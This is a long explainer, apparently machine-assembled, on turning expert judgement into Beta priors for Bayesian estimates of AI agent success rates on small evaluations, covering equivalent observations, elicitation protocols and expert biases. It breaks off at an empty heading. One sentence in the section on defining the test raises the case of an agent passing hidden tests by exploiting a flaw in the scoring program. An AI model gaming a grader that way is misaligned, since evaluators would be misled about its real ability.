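# Turning expert judgement about AI model performance into prior distributions

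## What is a prior for a model evaluation, and when does it change the answer?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution, or prior, is a probability distribution that an analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution that describes what the analyst should believe afterwards. An analyst can obtain a prior through expert elicitation, which means questioning experts in a structured way and recording their beliefs as probabilities. Risk analysts in industries such as nuclear power rely on elicitation when they have too little data to do without judgement.

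Testing AI models has come to resemble those industries. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score the results. Hard, realistic tasks cost a lot to build and run, so many evaluations contain few of them. But the people involved usually have a view of how the model will do, because they have seen its predecessor or because they wrote the tasks and know where models get stuck. An elicited prior records that view in a form that other people can inspect and that can be used in the calculation.

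An expert who knows an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) might expect it to solve about 30% of a set of 20 tasks. If the agent then solves 13, or 65%, the estimate of its capability depends heavily on whether it takes the expert's view into account.

### From prior to posterior

The success rate, θ, is the unknown long-run share of such tasks that the model solves. The score of 13 out of 20 is evidence about θ, but another 20 tasks of the same sort might have produced 10 successes, or 15.

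Analysts usually describe beliefs about a success rate with a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. The density is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1)

and the mean is a/(a+b). The larger the sum a + b, the narrower the curve around a given mean. Beta(1,1) is a flat line, which treats every success rate as equally likely, and analysts call it the flat prior. A prior that favours some rates over others because of earlier knowledge is an informative prior.

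Now assume that each task is an independent trial which the model passes with probability θ. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli trial. The probability of a particular record with s successes and f failures is then θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, and the exponents add up:

θ^(a+s−1) × (1−θ)^(b+f−1)

Apart from a constant, that is the density of Beta(a+s, b+f). The update therefore adds the number of successes to a and the number of failures to b.

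Suppose the expert's view converts to a Beta(6,14) prior. Its mean is 6/20, or 30%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 13% and 51%, so the expert is far from certain. After 13 successes and 7 failures, the posterior is Beta(19,21), with a mean of 19/40, or 47.5%. With a flat prior, the same results give Beta(14,8), with a mean of 14/22, or 63.6%.

A gap of 16 percentage points matters to anyone who has to act on the result. Suppose they need to know whether the agent solves more than half of such tasks. Under the expert's prior, the probability that it does is 3% before the test and 37% afterwards. Under the flat prior, it is 91% afterwards.

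### How much the prior weighs

Write κ for a + b and n for the number of tasks attempted. The posterior mean then splits into two parts:

(a+s)/(κ+n) = κ/(κ+n) × a/κ + n/(κ+n) × s/n

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/κ, and the observed success rate, s/n. The prior's weight is κ/(κ+n). Here κ acts as a number of tasks already attempted, so statisticians call these equivalent observations, or pseudo-counts. The expert's prior in the example counts as 20 tasks and the evaluation has 20 tasks, so the posterior mean is halfway between 30% and 65%. The flat prior counts as two tasks, one solved and one failed, so it also lowers the estimate slightly, from 65% to 63.6%.

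If the observed rate stays at 65% while the evaluation grows, the choice between the priors soon stops mattering:

| Tasks attempted | Tasks solved | Weight of the expert's prior | Posterior mean, expert's prior | Posterior mean, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 50% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 65 | 16.7% | 59.2% | 64.7% |
| 300 | 195 | 6.3% | 62.8% | 64.9% |
| 1,000 | 650 | 2.0% | 64.3% | 65.0% |

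This prior carries as much weight as 20 tasks, so an evaluation needs 19 times as many, or 380, to reduce the prior's weight to 5%.

A prior moves the posterior mean away from the observed rate only when the prior mean differs from that rate. The shift equals the prior's weight times the distance between the two. If the expert had expected 65%, the prior would have left the mean there and only narrowed the range around it. In the example, the prior both moves the mean and narrows the range. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 32% to 63% with the expert's prior and from 43% to 82% with the flat one. The observed 65% falls just outside the narrower range, a sign that the prior and the results conflict, which calls for a separate check.

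The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 20 tasks come in four groups of five near-copies, they carry less information than 20 independent tasks would, and a correct analysis would give the prior more than half the weight.

### Where evaluations are small

An expert's prior worth 20 tasks has almost no effect in a benchmark with thousands of questions, but many newer benchmarks are much smaller. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the examples of AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 problems; MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning engineering competitions; and FrontierMath, with around 300 very hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems. The expert's prior would have a weight of 57% against AIME, 21% against MLE Bench, and 91% in a category with two problems. The prior also matters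 in large benchmarks when somebody wants a score for each sub-task.

The data shortage is worse for agents, because each attempt is a long run of paid computation. According to the summary page for *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, solving a single task often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 an attempt, the 20-task evaluation costs $6,000 and the 1,000-task version costs $300,000. In the full paper, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) expect such costs to leave more and more evaluations with fewer than 20 to 30 data points. Their own agent dataset has ten repeats per task, because running the models at high reasoning effort was expensive.

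### Flat or informative

Analysts who use Bayesian methods in AI evaluations disagree about which prior to start from. Bowyer and colleagues start from a flat prior, but they mainly criticise error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the familiar "plus or minus two standard errors" in large samples. They tested these error bars on simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 rates from the flat distribution Beta(1,1) and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset, they computed intervals by several methods, then measured each method's coverage, the proportion of its intervals that contained the true rate.

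At 100 questions, CLT intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a simulated model got every question right, or every question wrong, the CLT interval had zero width, wrongly implying no uncertainty. Bayesian intervals from the flat prior stayed close to their nominal coverage even in the smallest datasets, as did Wilson intervals, which use a non-Bayesian formula designed for proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) later reported a similar pattern. With 15 pass-or-fail results, intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, contained the true value about 69% of the time, compared with about 96% for Wilson intervals.

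The flat prior performs well partly because the simulation draws the true rates from that same distribution. When an analyst's prior matches the distribution of true rates, Bayesian intervals are mathematically guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues address this in an appendix by keeping the flat prior for the analysis but drawing the true rates from Beta(10,10), Beta(100,20) or Beta(20,100), which concentrate around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide when there was little data, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. They saw much the same behaviour when they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each.

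The appendix covers only one kind of mismatch, a vague prior used when the rates cluster, and the resulting intervals are somewhat too wide, which is a mild failure. An expert's prior can instead be definite and wrong, and the error is serious when the prior is far off. In the 20-task example, if the agent's true rate is 65%, the 95% interval from the expert's Beta(6,14) prior will contain it in only about 42% of repeated evaluations, against 97% for the interval from a flat prior. If the true rate is 30%, as the expert expects, the expert's prior gives a modest gain in precision. A typical result of 6 out of 20 then gives an interval 28 percentage points wide instead of 38.

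Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors because they want error bars that depend only on the benchmark results. They accept that an informative prior can tighten the bars, but the best intervals require the true prior information, which they consider usually unavailable or unreliable. They add that choosing a particular prior can be arbitrary and can introduce unwanted bias.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, also adopt the flat prior, as a "conservative and reproducible starting point", but they allow for other priors. They give a model repeated attempts at each question and allow more than two outcomes per attempt, so they use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to several categories. With a flat prior, their posterior mean ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so the prior cannot reorder a leaderboard. The benefit of the Bayesian approach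 here is the intervals it provides.

Hariri and colleagues then tested an informative prior on synthetic models. Each of eight models was a list of 30 success probabilities, one per question. They simulated an update by perturbing the distributions behind the lists, which changed the ranking of the models in about 86% of cases. They used 1 to 16 trials per question from the old versions as the prior for the new ones, and repeated each setting 50,000 times. When the new versions had only a few trials of their own, this prior gave a more accurate ranking than the flat prior did. With 16 old trials per question, however, it became less accurate than the flat prior as new trials accumulated. The old results were relevant but weighted too heavily, which is the same error as setting κ too high. Hariri and colleagues name expert-elicited priors as one direction for future work, alongside priors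 from past runs and priors that depend on the domain or task. They also warn that people could cherry-pick priors to exaggerate a model's performance, and they ask anyone who uses their own prior to document it.

Luettgau and colleagues argue against using flat priors by default. Evaluators have experience of similar evaluations and of earlier models from the same family or developer. They also expect a model to answer more easy questions correctly than hard ones, and would distrust results that showed the opposite. The researchers see no reason to leave such knowledge unstated, and conclude that a flat prior often cannot be defended as a reasonable choice. To the objection that priors are subjective, they reply that other researchers can criticise a stated prior. They prefer mildly informative priors, which exclude little and which data can easily overturn. The priors in their first worked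 example, a regression model for several domains at once, centre overall performance on a 50% success rate, so they do not express any expert's opinion of the model under test.

The flat prior looks hard to defend as a description of what anybody believes. Applied to 20 tasks, it gives every score from 0 to 20 the same probability, 1 in 21, and few people who had watched the previous model at work would consider those scores equally likely. Whether an expert's prior is better depends on how well experts predict the performance of AI models and whether they know how uncertain they ought to be. These are questions about people's track records, and no statistical principle can settle them. When the experts' track record is thin, an analyst loses nothing by reporting both answers, 47.5% and 63.6%, so that readers can see how far apart they are. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to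 Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) takes that idea further and reports envelopes of posterior distributions instead of a single curve.

### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Expert elicitation means drawing out people's beliefs, but in AI testing "elicitation" usually means capability elicitation, which is prompting, tooling or training a model so that it shows its full ability. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word this way in an example headed "Elicitation", which concerns how far models improve on an agent benchmark when they use more reasoning effort on each task.

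An expert's estimate of 30% applies to a model with particular tools, a set number of attempts and a set reasoning budget. If the testers improve the tools after the expert has answered, they are no longer measuring the success rate the expert was asked about. The 13 successes might then reflect better capability elicitation, and the expert's original judgement could still have been sound.

### Whether anyone has done it

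No preprint up to autumn 2026 appears to report an AI evaluation that uses a success-rate prior formally elicited from people, though several published projects come close. Laboratories and government testers may use such priors internally without publishing them.

In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the Beta update in a setting much like the running example. They predict how a system will do on a new benchmark from at most 31 revealed outcomes. They report that their method's prediction error in a competition was 24.6% lower than that of always guessing 0.5. They based their prior on public evaluation counts, without consulting experts.

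*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) did question experts formally, using the IDEA protocol, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then estimate again. But the experts estimated how a given level of benchmark performance would change the parameters of a risk model, and were not asked to predict the benchmark score itself.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured 240 participants' expectations of an AI's accuracy before they saw it work. Each participant went through three tasks. The researchers studied these expectations as psychology and did not use them to estimate the AI's accuracy. Their main finding is a reason for caution about using such beliefs as priors. Participants' expectations for a new task followed the opinion of the AI they had formed on the previous task, while the AI's actual accuracy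 on that previous task had no significant effect.

Software engineers have worked for longer on a related problem, judging how likely a safety-critical program is to fail when called upon. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes their response, conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses the difficulty of finding a prior that captures all of an assessor's beliefs and nothing more. The method supports the most pessimistic reliability claims that the evidence allows. Researchers have applied it to the safety of autonomous vehicles, but the unknown there is a failure rate that people hope is tiny, whereas an AI agent might solve a third of its tasks or two thirds.

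## What should an expert be asked, and how?

Because an expert's "about 30%" holds only for one particular test set-up, the analyst settles the test conditions first and asks for numbers afterwards.

### Defining the success rate

In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), the statistician Anthony O'Hagan describes how this works in SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A facilitator runs the session and writes down an exact definition of the unknown quantity. All the experts have to agree on it, because otherwise each may interpret the question differently. In an AI evaluation, most of the definition concerns the test set-up. For the 20-task example it might look like this:

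| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 software-repair tasks, drawn at random from a larger pool |
| Model | One named version, at a stated level of reasoning effort |
| Tools and scaffold | A command line and a file editor, without internet access, in the evaluators' standard scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Token budget | 2 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) |
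| Scoring rule | Solved if all hidden tests pass; a refusal or an exhausted budget counts as a failure |
| Capability elicitation | Two weeks of work on prompts and tools, using separate practice tasks |

Suppose two experts both believe the agent has a 30% chance of solving any one of these tasks in a single attempt. One assumes the question means a single attempt and answers 30%. The other is used to evaluations that allow three attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, so this expert answers 66%. An analyst who didn't specify the number of attempts would mistake the gap for a large disagreement about the agent, and might average the answers to 48%, which neither expert believes for either one attempt or three.

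A formula cannot reliably convert an expert's estimate of the single-attempt success rate into a rate for three attempts. If the agent has a 30% chance at every task, three independent attempts raise its success rate to 66%. If it has no chance at half the tasks and a 60% chance at each of the others, its single-attempt rate is still 30%, but three attempts raise it only to 47%. The right conversion depends on how the expert thinks difficulty varies between tasks, so the analyst would have to go back and ask.

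The evaluators' effort is probably the hardest condition to specify. A team that improves the scaffold until the score stops rising will get a result close to the model's maximum, and higher than a team using default settings would get. The definition can state the effort in working days or give a rule for when to stop. It should also cover awkward cases, such as an agent that passes the hidden tests by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

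The people who will run the test are well placed to find gaps in a question's wording. In an exercise reported in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the agencies that collected the data reviewed the clarity of 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Experts in the IDEA protocol also clarify what each question means before they answer it in private (*Who to Trust?*, 2018).

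### Four question formats

Once the analyst has fixed the definition, they can question the expert in several ways. Suppose the expert's beliefs match the Beta(6,14) prior used earlier. The answers below all describe that distribution, to within rounding.

A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of falling below. SHELF's quartile method obtains three of them by repeatedly cutting a range into equally likely parts:

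1. The expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, such that a true rate outside them would be very surprising. In the example these might be 5% and 60%.
2. The facilitator asks the expert to imagine a report that the true rate is 62%. If the expert would suspect a mistake in the report, the limit stands. If the report seems believable, the expert raises the limit.
3. The expert gives the median, the value that the rate is equally likely to be above or below. Here it is 29%.
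4. The expert divides each half again. If the rate is below 29%, it is equally likely to be above or below 23%. If it is above 29%, the dividing point is 37%.

The expert should now be equally willing to bet on each of four ranges: below 23%, 23% to 29%, 29% to 37%, and above 37%. In a variant, the expert divides the range into thirds. *Understanding current UK practice for the incidental identification of vertebral fragility fractures* applies the quartile method to proportions, using individual interviews that followed a protocol written in advance.

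In the roulette method, the analyst divides the scale into bins and the expert distributes chips among them. The experts in *Dietary reference values for sodium* had 20 chips each, with each chip representing a probability of 5%. With bins ten percentage points wide, the expert in the example would place three chips between 10% and 20%, seven between 20% and 30%, six between 30% and 40%, three between 40% and 50%, and one between 50% and 60%. The equipment can be simple. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment*, a study of footrot in sheep, vets stuck five-pence coins to a laminated sheet with adhesive putty so that they could easily change their minds.

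In the IDEA protocol's four-step question, the expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, then states how likely the interval between the first two is to contain the truth. The answers here would be 15%, 45%, 30% and "about 85% sure". When the unknown is the probability of a single event, a three-step version omits the confidence rating. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used such questions to ask how likely a social-science claim was to replicate.

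The remaining format asks how many of the 20 tasks the agent will solve, rather than its success rate. The expert's best guess is 6, with a range from 3 to 9. As percentages of 20 tasks, those limits are again 15% and 45%, but the expert should be only about 78% sure that the count will fall in this range, because the long-run rate might be 30% and the agent could still solve 10 by chance.

Each format yields a few numbers or a pile of chips, to which the analyst later fits a distribution.

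### Asking about results instead of rates

Statisticians call the count question predictive elicitation, because the expert predicts data. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, give the usual argument for it, which is that experts ought to know what data in their field look like but may find a model parameter hard to think about. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, trace this view back to statisticians who observed in 1980 that even experienced people have trouble answering questions about parameters. Anyone can check a prediction of 6 out of 20 against the actual result, but they can't check an estimate of θ this way because θ is never observed.

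A prediction mixes two sources of uncertainty, a difficulty that Mikkola and colleagues also discuss. The expert does not know the success rate θ, and chance would affect the score even if they did. For a Beta(6,14) prior and 20 tasks, the variance of the number of successes is 8, of which 4 comes from not knowing θ and 4 from chance.

An expert predicting how many of 20 tasks a model will solve can easily forget either the uncertainty in θ or the variation due to chance. Suppose the expert considers only the uncertainty in θ and converts it into tasks, which gives a range with a variance of 4. Even if θ were known to be exactly 30%, chance alone would produce a variance of 20 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 4.2, so no prior with a mean of 30% can reproduce the expert's answer. A slightly wider range would fit a prior, but that prior would be so narrow that the 20 results would barely change it.

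Falconer and colleagues add that predictive methods take longer and are more complex. In a regression with many coefficients, the extra work may be unavoidable. A success rate is much easier because it is the long-run average of observable results, and Mikkola and colleagues note that this can justify a direct question. A sensible compromise is to ask how many tasks the agent would solve if it attempted 1,000 of the same kind. The question is still about countable results, but chance now adds a standard deviation of only about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points from the expert's uncertainty about θ.

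### Anchoring, availability and overconfidence

Anchoring happens when people start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. O'Hagan demonstrated it in ten of his training courses by asking participants for the probability that the 2011 census had recorded more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had recorded more than 2 million. The order of the two questions was random, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions, and the pattern held in every course with one exception. O'Hagan notes that his participants were not a proper random sample.

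In AI evaluation, the obvious anchor is the previous model's score. SHELF gives some protection against anchors that come from the questioning, because the facilitator suggests no numbers and the expert's own limits lie on either side of the median, so their effects on it should roughly cancel. It doesn't protect against a score the expert already knows. The expert should use that score, because it is good evidence, and the only risk is allowing too little for what has changed since. Showing the expert several earlier models' scores, with their dates and test conditions, would at least replace the single number with a trend.

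Availability is the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, which is often recent evidence or evidence that the expert helped to produce. A developer may think first of yesterday's impressive demonstration, while a task writer may remember the afternoon when the agent got stuck in a loop. To counter this, SHELF uses a dossier that collects the most relevant evidence in one document. The experts read a draft, send in anything missing and review the final version before they make their judgements. O'Hagan notes that experts using other protocols also review evidence, generally with less emphasis on a formal dossier.

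Overconfidence harms a prior most directly, because a range that is too narrow converts into too many equivalent observations. In some of the studies that O'Hagan reviews, as few as 65% of the intervals that people were supposedly 95% sure of contained the true value. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, also found significant overconfidence among specialists when he reanalysed expert judgements from fields including healthcare and volcanology. Some of the apparent overconfidence may arise because researchers choose quantities with surprising values, but experts may also feel that a narrow range makes them look knowledgeable.

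People also seem unable to tell 95% from "almost certain". O'Hagan asked participants in one course to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport on a Friday evening, a journey that normally takes 33 minutes. One group first gave a time they were 95% sure of not exceeding, and the other first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This was one small sample, but it helps to explain why SHELF uses the outer limits only to get the expert to consider a wide range of values, and uses the quartiles to measure uncertainty. The IDEA question avoids the problem by letting experts choose their own limits and then asking how likely the true value is to lie between them.

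Falconer and colleagues list expert fatigue among the things that distort answers. Fatigue also limits how finely an analyst can divide a benchmark, because a four-step question for each of 23 categories requires 92 answers.

### Experiments that compare the formats

Researchers have rarely tested these formats against each other. Mikkola and colleagues found very few empirical comparisons of elicitation methods, all in specific applications. O'Hagan thinks nobody can say which of the leading protocols is best, because a proper trial would have to randomly assign many genuine experts to protocols and ask them about quantities whose true values later became known. That last condition could be easier to meet in AI evaluation than in most fields, since results often arrive within days.

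An analyst can fix the probabilities and ask the expert for values, as in the quartile method, or fix the values and ask for probabilities, as with fixed bins. Mikkola and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Abbas and colleagues with 103 judges, which found a "slight but consistent superiority" for fixing the probabilities.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) supports the four-step question with three studies. In two of them, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public-health experts predicted rates of infectious disease. In the other, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those had different participants and questions.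 The second and third studies are more informative because they compared the four-step question directly with a three-point question that had a preset confidence level. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

Evidence on the roulette method conflicts. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* credits it with improving accuracy and countering overconfidence, partly because experts immediately see the shape of their answer. But O'Hagan warns that people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. When he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, one group had "less than 60" as its lowest category and gave it an average probability of 7.7%. Another group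 saw the same range split into two categories and gave them 10.4% in total. Experts may also arrange the chips into a pleasing shape. For these reasons the SHELF guidance recommends quartiles or thirds, even though experts find the chips easy to use.

Earlier experiments compared 90% intervals calculated from the probabilities people assigned to bins with 90% intervals that other people stated directly. The calculated intervals were wider and contained the truth more often. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bins looked more effective than they were, because some participants might have put probability into a bin just because it was there.

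Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In their first study, 511 people predicted the winners of four American football games. They then either distributed probability over eight ranges for the points difference or gave a 90% interval for it. Finally, all of them rated their confidence in their predictions. The second study added a small bet and a group that did neither task. Across ten preregistered studies, filling in a distribution sometimes made no difference but usually made people more confident. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, and suggest that the exercise reinforces what people already believe.

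The participants in these studies were members of the public predicting sports results and other people's preferences. The studies measured confidence in a best guess, while a prior depends on the width of the whole distribution. So they do not show that roulette priors are too narrow, but they do undermine the claim that placing chips makes people more cautious.

A less familiar format, in which people make choices instead of stating estimates, may work better than any of these. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* tested a computer program that kept the range of values people's choices had not ruled out. Across four experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight formats that required direct estimates. It also produced more accurate best guesses, including in a forecasting task.

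The format experts find most comfortable is not necessarily the most accurate. *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* recommends four fixed intervals because respondents preferred them, although the finer histogram seemed to give more precise results. It also suggests a short test of statistical skills for experts whose background doesn't make their skill level clear.

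For a single success rate, the quartile method and the four-step question both seem reasonable. Neither has been accurate enough for an analyst to take an expert's range at face value. Even the four-step intervals missed the true value about a third of the time, when they should have missed it only a fifth of the time.

### What the expert may see

An expert should see the full definition of the test, sample tasks, and earlier models' scores with the conditions under which they were tested. The expert may also consider the new model's scores on other benchmarks. None of this evidence will be used again as data in the calculation.

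If the expert sees partial results from the evaluation before giving a prior, the analyst may count those results twice. Suppose the expert starts from Beta(6,14) and then hears that the agent has solved 7 of its first 10 tasks. An expert who updates correctly now believes Beta(13,17), with a mean of 43%. If the analyst takes this as the prior and adds all 20 results, 13 of them successes, the posterior is Beta(26,24), with a mean of 52% instead of the correct 47.5%. Counting the first ten tasks twice also makes the posterior too narrow.

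If the analyst knows exactly which results the expert saw, the analyst can fix this by adding only the other ten, of which the agent solved six. That gives the correct posterior, Beta(19,21). But an expert may have heard only that the run was "going well", in which case the analyst can't tell what to leave out. Mikkola and colleagues mention experimental methods in which experts see the data while they answer, but call this unconventional.

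Leaks can also come from trial runs. A developer who has tried the model on some of the 20 tasks has seen partial results, even if the official evaluation has not begun. Trying the model on other tasks is harmless as long as the analyst does not also count those results as data. The analyst should ask each expert about such exposure and can record the answer beside any conflicts of interest, which the SHELF forms already cover.

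### Recording the answer before the run

A time-stamp is the simplest evidence that a prior came before the results. Without one, readers cannot rule out that somebody adjusted the expert's 30% after seeing 13 successes, or asked several experts and kept the most convenient answer. Hariri and colleagues' warning about cherry-picked priors applies here. The problem can arise even with honest experts, because people who know a result may misremember what they expected.

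SHELF's forms record the time and place of the session, the participants and their training, and the steps that led to each distribution. O'Hagan values them because they let anyone who receives a distribution judge whether to adopt it. For an AI evaluation, the record should also contain the test definition, the version of the dossier and the expert's unedited answers. The team can deposit this record with an outside party, or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the contents.

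The deadline for the expert's answer is the start of the first scored attempt, because staff may be able to see results while the run is still going. Hu and Simmons similarly collected the predictions for their first football study on 9 October 2020, two days before the games. If the evaluators change the test conditions after the expert has answered, they need a new, time-stamped answer before they start the agent.

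## How is a judgement converted into a number of equivalent observations?

A Beta prior has two parameters, a and b, and the expert's expected success rate, m, fixes only their ratio. The analyst must also find κ, the number of equivalent observations, and can then set a = κm and b = κ(1−m). If m is 30%, a κ of 20 gives Beta(6,14) and a κ of 80 gives Beta(24,56). After 13 successes in 20 tasks, the posterior mean is 47.5% with the weaker prior and 37% with the stronger one.

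Analysts can ask for κ directly, ask how the expert would react to imagined results, calculate κ from a standard deviation, or fit it to a range. A perfectly consistent expert would arrive at the same κ by every method. Robert Winkler, who compared several such techniques in *The Assessment of Prior Distributions in Bayesian Analysis* (1967), did not expect real people to be this consistent. He thought that people do not have a ready-made prior in their heads, so the method of questioning can affect the resulting distribution.

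### Asking for the count outright

The analyst can ask, "How many test results of this kind would tell you as much about the agent as everything you know now?" If the expert answers 20 and expects 30% of them to be successes, then a is 6 and b is 14. Winkler called this an equivalent prior sample.

Asking an expert how many test results their knowledge is worth gives an answer in the right unit, but hardly anyone has practice at judging this. An expert may have watched the agent's predecessor attempt 200 tasks, but those results concern a different model, and there is no obvious way to tell how many results for the new model they are worth. *Elicitation of Weibull priors* (2010), which deals with equipment lifetimes, also treats a prior as the information in a virtual sample, but holds that an expert cannot supply that sample directly. It recommends questions that an expert can answer without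 knowing statistics, such as how likely a machine is to break down before a certain time.

Verbal descriptions are even less precise. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) told a language model that somebody was "quite confident" that a coin was fair, and the model converted this into a Beta(5,5) prior. That prior is equivalent to ten flips and leaves about a 10% chance that the coin's long-run share of heads is below 25% or above 75%. Many people who say they are quite confident that a coin is fair would mean something much stronger.

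### Reacting to imagined results

Winkler's other indirect technique, the hypothetical future sample, replaces the hard question with two easier ones. The expert first gives an estimate, here 30%. The analyst then asks, "Suppose the agent attempts 10 of these tasks and solves 6. What would your estimate be then?" The expert might say 40%.

Write m′ for the revised estimate, n for the number of imagined tasks and y for the imagined success rate. The posterior mean is a weighted average, so m′ = (κm + ny)/(κ + n). Solving for κ gives

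κ = n × (y − m′)/(m′ − m)

In the example, the equivalent number of observations is 10 × (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.40 − 0.30), or 20. The less an expert's estimate moves toward the imagined result, the higher this number is.

The formula is sensitive to rounding. People tend to give estimates in steps of five percentage points, and an answer of 35% would have produced a κ of 50, while 45% would have produced 10. A larger imagined sample reduces this sensitivity, up to a point. If the analyst imagines 12 successes in 20 tasks, an error of one percentage point in the answer changes κ by about 3, compared with about 4 for 3 successes in 5. κ is most stable when the imagined sample is about as large as κ itself and its success rate is far from the expert's expectation. But if the analyst imagines 19 successes in 20, a sensible expert may suspect a fault in the scoring program, and a Beta prior cannot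 represent that suspicion.

*A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution* offers some support for using imagined results. In a simulation that explicitly modelled experts' errors, this method appeared less sensitive to those errors than a rival method by Chaloner and Duncan.

An analyst can also ask an expert for estimates after several imagined results, then find the prior that best fits all the answers. Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* with ten clinicians, for a trial of an exercise programme for stroke patients. The clinicians estimated how much the average distance patients walked in six minutes would change over a year. Each gave one estimate without any data and 15 more after imagined results, which combined samples of 10, 30 or 100 patients with average changes between −30 and +30 metres. They did not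 have to state how uncertain they were. The researchers then searched for the Normal (bell-shaped) prior whose posterior means came closest to the 16 answers.

The fitted standard deviations ranged from 0.2 to 118.6 metres. The clinician with the largest had apparently misunderstood the questions. The clinician with the smallest had answered very consistently, but the answers implied near certainty that nothing would change. After a revision, that clinician's fitted standard deviation was zero, so no trial result could have moved the prior. As Ouyang and colleagues stress, consistent answers do not guarantee a believable prior.

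Many of the first answers were inconsistent, so the researchers sent each clinician written feedback, and seven of the ten revised their estimates. Five of those seven had first given answers that typically differed from the fitted ones by about 6 metres or more, and four of the five reduced the difference to below 4 metres. Some clinicians said they felt under pressure to change their answers. The researchers describe the revised priors as only modestly different, except for the clinician who had misunderstood, but the change can be large when measured in equivalent observations. One clinician's standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 7.4 metres, which multiplies the number of equivalent observations by about four.

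The same check works for a success rate. Suppose the expert who moved to 40% after 6 successes in 10 says 45% after 24 successes in 40. The first answer implies a count of 20 and the second a count of 40. With a count of 20, the second answer would have been 50%. The analyst can point this out and ask which answer the expert wants to keep.

### Using a standard deviation

If the expert's uncertainty comes as a standard deviation, s, the conversion takes one line. The variance of a Beta distribution is m(1−m)/(κ+1). Setting this equal to s² and solving for κ gives

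κ = m(1−m)/s² − 1

With m = 0.30 and s = 0.10, that is 0.21/0.01 − 1, or 20. Because the formula squares s, small changes in the stated uncertainty have large effects:

| Standard deviation | Equivalent observations | Weight of the prior against 20 tasks | Posterior mean after 13 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83 | 81% | 36.8% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 0.15 | 8.3 | 29% | 54.7% |
| 0.20 | 4.3 | 18% | 58.9% |

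An overconfident expert who gives a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10 raises the number of equivalent observations from 20 to 83. The evaluators would then have to run 83 tasks instead of 20 before the results carried as much weight as the prior. At $300 an attempt, the extra 63 tasks would cost $18,900.

For a given standard deviation, the number of equivalent observations also depends on the mean. At an expected rate of 50%, an s of 0.10 gives 24 equivalent observations. At 5% it gives fewer than four, and the resulting Beta distribution is concentrated near zero. An expert who says "5%, give or take 10 points" probably has a lopsided range in mind, because the rate cannot be negative, and the analyst should ask for that range.

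Few people think in standard deviations. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* reports that, according to the literature, experts' estimates of the elements of a distribution are unsatisfactory, and it casts doubt on whether experts can supply all the elements in a single step. The analyst therefore often works back from a range. For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the middle 90% spans about 3.3 standard deviations, so a 90% range from 15% to 48% implies an s of about 0.10.

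### Fitting a range

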